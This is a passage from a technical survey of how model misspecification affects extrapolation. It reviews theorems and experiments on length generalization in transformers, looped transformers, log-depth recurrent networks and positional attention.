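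In general, this method has a squared test error of at most 17ε² plus the same statistical term as least squares. With enough data, the guarantee is better than the worst case for least squares if C is above 17. However, the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable. It also requires a finite C, so it gives no guarantee for test inputs outside the training support.

The assumption that some function in the class is close to the true one at every input is essential. If the class contained only B, the average training error of B would still be small, but a learner restricted to the class would have to return B and would have a test error of 0.24. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) studies covariate shift in another misspecified setting, where the true function is typically less regular than the functions in the class.

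### Amplification along a sequence

In models that generate sequences, misspecification can amplify errors even without a distribution shift. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained to predict each of H tokens from the tokens before it. Error is the squared Hellinger distance between the true and learned distributions over whole sequences, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. This error has a bound that doesn't grow with H if the class contains the true distribution, but otherwise it can be about H times the error of the best model in the class.

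*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. A rare context occurs with probability 1/H, and every token in it is 1. In this context, the model assigns probability σ(θ) to a 1, where σ is the sigmoid. In the common context, the tokens are fair coin flips, and the model assigns probability σ(θ/√H) to a 1.

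With θ = 0, the model is exactly right in the common context and has a total error of at most 2/H. But the rare context adds a large loss at each of its H tokens, which makes up for its low probability, so maximum likelihood selects θ = 1. For H = 10,000, the selected model produces about 5,025 ones on average in the common context instead of 5,000, which is half a standard deviation too many. This shift stays at about half a standard deviation as H grows, while the best model's error shrinks towards zero.

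Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can have an amplification factor proportional to H. Another estimator keeps the factor constant, but it requires an impractical min-max optimization. For a class of linear models with binary tokens and d parameters, Jiang and colleagues give an efficient learner with a factor of order min(d, √H). Under a standard assumption from complexity theory, they prove that no efficient learner that returns a model from the class can achieve a factor of smaller order than √H for every d.

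These results use the same sequence length in training and test. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives a bound for longer test sequences. In its setting, the label depends on a few tokens that lie close together, and the class consists of idealized attention models that can pick them out. Suppose some function in the class has an average error of at most δ at every length. In a natural case, where the relevant group of tokens is equally likely to appear anywhere, a model trained on sequences of up to T tokens has an average error at length t of at most

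T²·t³·δ.

For T = 50 and t = 100, this is 2.5 billion times δ. The paper does not optimize the bound, which is far too large to predict a real model's error, but it shows that a small misspecification need not prevent length generalization, provided the approximation holds at every length.

### The cost of a larger class

A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it can also contain more functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. The table shows the best fits to x³ from three polynomial classes, again with training inputs between 0 and 1.

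| Class | Largest error between 0 and 1 | Error at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most 1 | 0.30 | 24.5 |
| Degree at most 2 | 0.05 | 15.25 |
| Degree at most 3 | 0 | 0 |

Going from degree 1 to degree 2 reduces the largest training error to a sixth of its previous value, but 62% of the error at x = 3 remains. This makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. Polynomials of degree up to 10 also include x³, but small errors in the fit can then become very large outside the interval. The class of all continuous functions includes x³ too, but like the high-capacity classes that contain "f plus a constant", it gives no guarantee.

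Sequence models involve a similar trade-off. Yang and colleagues found a computable bound for a fragment of C-RASP that excludes majority. The full language includes majority but has no computable bound.

### What the training data can reveal

If the labels contain no noise and training finds the exact minimum, any remaining training error proves that the class excludes the true function. With noisy labels, a pattern in the errors can show this too. For example, the line x − 1/6, fitted to x² on [0, 1], is too low near 0 and 1 and too high in between. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 400 examples are typically enough for the estimated coefficient of an added x² term to be three standard errors from zero.

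A perfect fit is evidence that the true function is in the class only if the class could have failed to fit the data. In the earlier table with 100 rows and 100 columns, an additive function can match any values in the 199 connecting cells, so fitting them perfectly is no evidence that the true function is additive, and testing that requires data from additional cells.

Training length works the same way. Suppose the class contains all sums g(x₁) + … + g(xₜ), while the true function is x₁ at length 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at length 2. Training on single tokens gives g(x) = x with no training error, but the model then returns 1.8 instead of 2.61 for (0.9, 0.9). The very short training sequences that are enough for structured classes may therefore be too short to test those classes' assumptions.

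Testing a model thoroughly at the training lengths gives limited information about how it will do on longer inputs. In one experiment in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, transformers computed the parity of a string by writing down intermediate parities, either at every position or only at every second, third or fourth. All four versions were almost perfect at the training lengths, but on longer strings, models did better if they wrote down parities more often.

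### Tests on longer or recombined data

Labelled data from outside the training region provide a direct test. If a model is correct on 300 random sequences of length 20, its error rate at that length is below 1% with about 95% confidence. This result doesn't cover length 21 or sequences the test distribution rarely produces. A single held-out combination can be enough to reject a class. In the earlier two-by-two table, any noiseless label other than 6 in the missing cell rules out additivity.

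A model can fail a test because its class excludes the true function, or because the learner picked the wrong function from a class that contains the right one. Retraining with the longer or recombined data included helps distinguish the two. If the model then fits everything, the class was large enough for those inputs. If it still fails, either the class is too small or the optimizer did not find the right function. Ahuja and Mansouri retrained on longer sequences in their experiment with an offset, but not in their experiments with the wrong architecture.

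Without labels from the test region, a learner can still check whether the inputs have changed. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs and may refuse to return a classifier if it detects a shift. If the two input distributions are the same, it must return one with high probability. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to regression. When the learner returns a function, its error guarantee depends on the lowest training error in the class and on λ, the lowest combined training and test error. λ depends on the missing test labels, so the learner can certify its result relative to the best function in the class but can't determine whether that function is accurate on the test inputs.

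## What happens in trained networks when depth or size is restricted

The theorems identify classes that guarantee generalization, but they don't establish whether smaller or shallower networks extrapolate better after ordinary training. Experiments that test this have to separate three quantities: the number of parameters, the number of layers an input passes through, and the number of distinct layers. The last two differ when a network reuses its weights. A looped transformer, for example, applies the same stack of layers repeatedly. If it applies a four-layer stack ten times, the input passes through 40 layers, but only four are distinct, and the network has no more parameters than an ordinary four-layer one.

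### Early experiments on size and depth

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared four pretrained language models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. A second task was to find the final value of a variable in a short program, with training lengths of 3 to 8 and test lengths up to 19. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them. Model size made little difference, even though the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

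The models seem to have learned a shortcut. When every string had 30 bits and training included only strings with 10 to 20 ones, the fine-tuned model was always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model counted the ones and learned an answer for each count. They also found that runs with the same model, data and training loss could extrapolate very differently if the learning rate or batch size changed, so differences between model sizes can easily come from these settings instead. Larger models did do better when the prompt included a few worked examples with intermediate steps.

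*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) studies depth separately from size. The researchers fixed the number of parameters at 41, 134 or 374 million, narrowing the nonlinear part of every layer to make up for each added layer. They pretrained the models on about 131 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on four language tasks that test new combinations of familiar parts. In one task, the model must translate a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object into a logical formula, after seeing the word only as a subject in training.

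Deeper models generally did better, even when Petty and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss or equal loss on the fine-tuning distribution. On three of the tasks, the benefit levelled off after two to six layers at all three model sizes. On the two tasks based on logical formulas, depth mostly helped with familiar words in new roles. Even deep models of the largest size failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

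So for these tasks, a limit of one layer would have made composition worse. This doesn't contradict the one-block theorems, which assume that one block can compute the true function. Nobody knows whether one block can compute the translation from English into logical formulas.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, looked for an explanation in the task instead of the network. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Its programs cannot contain loops, and they can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one but cannot do other arithmetic with them. The conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

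1. Realizability: a single transformer can compute the correct next token at every length.
2. Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. Diversity: no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

The second condition limits the complexity of the true function, but the network may be able to compute many other functions. The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the training data, much like the minimum-complexity interpolator.

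Zhou and colleagues tested it on seven tasks.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
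| Copy a string with repeats | No | Fails at 50 |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance 5 tokens beyond training |
| Parity | No | No better than chance 5 tokens beyond training |

Network size doesn't explain these differences. The network had six layers, eight attention heads and a width of 512 for both copying tasks, but it extrapolated on only one.

The conjecture also predicted how changes to a task would affect the results. Parity has a short program if the network writes down the running parity at each 1 and the input labels every position. With this format, all networks trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit inputs perfectly. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, writing down intermediate steps that required a longer program made the results worse. The diversity of the training data also mattered, since networks in the counting task did not generalize at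 all if every training sequence had the same length.

The conjecture does not predict how far a network will extrapolate. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set may also be intractable, so the third condition is hard to check in advance. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the second condition, arguing that a small transformer might find a short program by chance, whereas a large one initially mixes many computations chaotically and may not find the program easily. This would be a reason to restrict size, but it is an expectation rather than an experimental result.

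Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, which has an exact definition. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes C-RASP with added position functions as the formal version of the conjecture. In this version, length generalization depends on whether a program for the task exists rather than on whether it is short. The paper also explains why fixed-size networks tend to fail on tasks with no such program. Even if a transformer can represent such a task at each length, it is likely to need more parameters or larger weights as the length grows.

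Huang and colleagues' tests on algorithmic tasks and formal languages agreed with this version. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) adds an efficient procedure that decides whether a language recognized by a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalized reliably to much longer strings when the language had such a program, but otherwise their accuracy collapsed soon after strings exceeded the training length.

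### A task that needs a second layer

A trained network may not use all of its layers. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests how many a network uses by switching off attention layers and checking whether it can still sort. Some two-layer networks needed only the first attention layer, and others needed both. Only those that used both could sort longer lists. Among four-layer networks, the runs that generalized were exactly those that used more than one layer. The random initial weights influenced how many layers a network used.

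A one-layer limit would therefore have excluded all the solutions that worked. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training finds the shortest program and that this program generalizes. Zhou and colleagues give a one-line RASP-L program for sorting, and each line needs at most one transformer layer, but the one-layer solutions found in training failed.

### Looped transformers

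A looped transformer can take more steps on longer inputs without new parameters, which suits tasks that repeat one operation. For parity, each round can move the input along by one position and combine the next bit with the running answer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which a single round has a RASP-L program and the number of rounds can grow with the input length. Parity, addition and copying with repeats are all such tasks, although none has a known short program without the loop.

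Fan and colleagues trained looped stacks of one to four layers on inputs of up to about 20 symbols. They supplied only the final answer and the number of rounds, which usually equalled the input length. The one-layer stack for parity remained nearly perfect on inputs longer than 40 bits. On addition and copying, looped networks were almost perfect at ten symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers failed. The ordinary transformers had 20 times as many distinct layers as the looped ones, or 20 for parity and 60 for addition.

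A network with shared weights that always ran 20 rounds extrapolated better than the ordinary transformer on addition, copying and multiplication, so weight sharing alone helped on some tasks. It still did worse than the network whose rounds increased with length. Unlike ordinary training, training with a varying number of rounds requires the correct number for every training example.

### Parameters, layers and shared layers compared

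*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the three quantities. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network must predict who holds which ball at the end. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. Looped networks ran one round per swap. The table gives the share of examples with all five balls correct, averaged over three runs. The parameter counts of the two ordinary networks are estimates based on the size of one layer.

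| Network | Width | Distinct layers | Parameters | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 128 | 1 | 0.24 million | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped | 128 | 4 | 0.83 million | 98.2% | 23.1% |
| Looped | 128 | 6 | 1.23 million | 97.5% | 19.3% |
| Looped | 256 | 1 | 0.94 million | 96.4% | 12.1% |
| Looped | 256 | 4 | 3.31 million | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Looped | 512 | 1 | 3.71 million | 98.0% | 15.1% |
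| Ordinary | 128 | 7 | 1.4 million | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 256 | 12 | 9.6 million | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The smallest looped network did better than an ordinary one with about 40 times as many parameters, but worse than the larger looped networks. Adding layers to the stack also helped more than adding width. With about 3.5 million parameters, the network with four layers solved 35.1% of the problems with 20 to 40 swaps, while the one with a single wide layer solved 15.1%. Six layers did no better than four, though the six-layer results varied widely between runs.

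Some of the benefit of a deeper stack may come from extra computation. On ten swaps, a four-layer stack applies 40 layers to the input, compared with 12 in the largest ordinary network. The seven-layer network is a fairer comparison for the one-layer loop, because both use about the same computation on the training lengths. On 11 to 19 swaps, the loop still scored 90.6%, against 28.1% for the seven-layer network.

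Adding layers doesn't seem to help transformers generalize to longer problems the way looping does. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers on questions that chain several facts together. They often did better than a four-layer transformer within the training range, but did not generalize to longer chains. Looped transformers did, and those trained with more loop iterations extrapolated further. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) found that looped attention also did better on longer sequences in an artificial language.

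The format of the input mattered even more than the size of the network. Jung and colleagues represented each swap as a single token and used no position encoding. When they added a standard absolute position encoding, the accuracy of the one-layer loop on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also split each swap into several tokens, it fell to 0.3%. All three versions were perfect on 2 to 10 swaps.

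No network in the study could handle 40 to 80 swaps. Running 25% more rounds at test time raised one network's accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but made no real difference on the longest problems.

### Why looped networks extrapolate, and why they stop

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined what looped networks compute in each round. In their main task, a network is given a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order. The networks had three shared layers, and training inputs had up to 12 tokens. In one type of network, the current entity stayed at a fixed position while attention moved one relation along the list in each round. In a second type, the intermediate entities moved along the sequence.

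For the first type, Liang and colleagues found an internal signal that marks whether the network has already used a relation. On inputs of 20 tokens, they replaced the internal state of the 14th relation with its state from two rounds after its use. Accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding a single vector calculated from relations 5 to 11 restored accuracy to its original 93.8%, while a random vector of equal size had no effect. The network was therefore using the same mechanism at a position that never occurred in training.

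On much longer inputs, the signals in both types of network became less reliable. The networks rarely corrected their own errors, so mistakes accumulated.

Sharing weights restricts the class less than it may seem to, because it doesn't force a network to do the same thing in every round. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a two-layer stack learned to take eight steps along a graph, and its intermediate predictions reached the answer by different routes. One version needed only six rounds for the eight steps, so rounds and steps could not correspond one to one. Liang and colleagues likewise found correct answers on long inputs without a consistent trace of all the intermediate results.

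### Recurrent networks of logarithmic depth

A looped transformer that needs one round per token takes 500 rounds on 500 tokens. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) introduced a network that takes only nine rounds. It learns one operator that merges two vectors into one. In each round it merges neighbouring pairs, which halves the length of the sequence, until a single vector remains. Going from 40 to 500 tokens therefore adds only three rounds, from six to nine.

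If the operator is associative, meaning that (a∘b)∘c equals a∘(b∘c), merging in pairs gives the same result as reading from left to right. The design favours associative operators but does not guarantee them.

Pert and colleagues trained small networks, with around 160,000 parameters, on 21 tasks that finite automata can solve. They trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows average accuracy on some of these tasks. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and the transformer uses ALiBi, an encoding based on the distance between tokens.

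| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Log-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 100% |
| Position on a cycle after a series of moves | 100% | 60.3% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Remember the first of four possible symbols | 61.4% | 100% | 40.3% | 100% |
| Matching brackets, up to 4 deep | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Matching brackets, up to 12 deep | 92.7% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 96.0% |

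The log-depth network was perfect on 18 of the 21 tasks. The other three involve brackets nested up to 6, 8 or 12 deep, and longer training strings raised its accuracy on them to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues attribute the original errors to missing combinations in the training data. The length bound for automata supports this explanation. An automaton for brackets up to 12 deep needs 14 states, one for each depth from 0 to 12 and one for rejected strings. Complete data up to length 26 would identify it among automata of that size. Strings of 40 symbols were therefore long enough by this measure, but a random sample may contain too few deeply nested strings.

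The advantage did not fully carry over to ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of digits. After training on inputs of 5 to 40 tokens, the log-depth network reached 67.8% on inputs of 60 to 80 tokens, with the same limits on nesting and list size as in training. Two less constrained networks that also merge vectors in a tree reached 72.5% and 79.2%. A bias that suits automata may be less useful here, because the order of merging matters in a nested expression.

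The original network gives one output for a whole sequence. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (Wang, Cingillioglu and Pert, 2026) extends it to predict at every position, as language models must.

### Attention based only on position

In an ordinary transformer, the attention weights depend on the content of the tokens. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) restricts them to depend on position alone. Each layer then combines the tokens in the same proportions for every input, so doubling all the input numbers doubles attention's output. In ordinary attention, scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the input, so doubling the numbers can multiply part of each score by four, which can change the weights.

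They compared the two kinds of attention in networks of the same depth and dimensions. The five tasks were sorting and computing running sums, minimums, medians and maximum subarray sums (the largest sum of any consecutive stretch so far). The networks trained on numbers between −2 and 2 and were tested on wider ranges. Both learned the tasks within the training range, but the positional network's error stayed much more stable as the range grew. The positional network also did better when the input mixed numbers with text labels and the task was, for example, to find the smallest value among a few named categories.

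Restricting a transformer to positional attention can increase the number of layers a task needs. An ordinary transformer can approximate the minimum of a list in one layer by putting nearly all its attention on the smallest number. A positional transformer can compare the numbers in pairs and keep the smaller of each pair at every layer, which takes three layers for eight numbers. More generally, Back de Luca and colleagues prove that positional attention can carry out the same parallel computations as ordinary attention, but their construction needs more layers by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

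Positional attention did poorly on induction-head tasks, where the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this up to three times. The positions it must attend to depend on the tokens. Ordinary transformers with three layers had almost no error on the training distribution, while positional ones did worse and needed more layers to improve. Both failed on sequences made of symbols absent from training. A large enough positional network can represent the task, so Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that the solution is hard to find by training.

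These experiments test larger numbers and new symbols but not longer inputs, which the networks could not process because their position encodings were fixed for one input length.

### How far the experiments test the theorems

Successful training runs cannot confirm Ahuja and Mansouri's guarantees, because the guarantees cover every function that fits the training distribution. A failure would refute a guarantee only if the network fitted that distribution exactly, and a finite test cannot establish this. The looped networks in the swapping task were correct on all 500 test examples within the training range, but this is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. Their failure at 40 to 80 swaps could mean that ten swaps are below the threshold length, or that small errors grew over many rounds. The second explanation is plausible because Liang and colleagues observed fading signals.

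Most of these networks also violate the theorems' assumptions. They use softmax attention and usually several layers, whereas Theorems 3 and 4 cover one block without softmax. Theorem 8 allows many blocks but requires their number to be fixed. In a looped network, the number of blocks grows with the input, so no single cover is guaranteed to work for all lengths.

Some networks extrapolate well even though no theorem here covers them. The simple recurrent network learned parity from strings of up to 40 bits and made no errors on the test strings of up to 500. Theorem 8 covers recurrent networks only if each update shrinks existing differences between states. If each update shrinks them by at least 10%, consider a string of 500 zeros and a string with a 1 followed by 499 zeros. The difference between their states after the first bit shrinks by a factor of at least about 10²³ by the end, although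 the correct answers are opposite. Such a network therefore cannot compute parity at every length if its output map has limited slope. Theorem 6 doesn't apply either, because it requires labels that reveal the whole hidden state, and a parity label gives only one bit.
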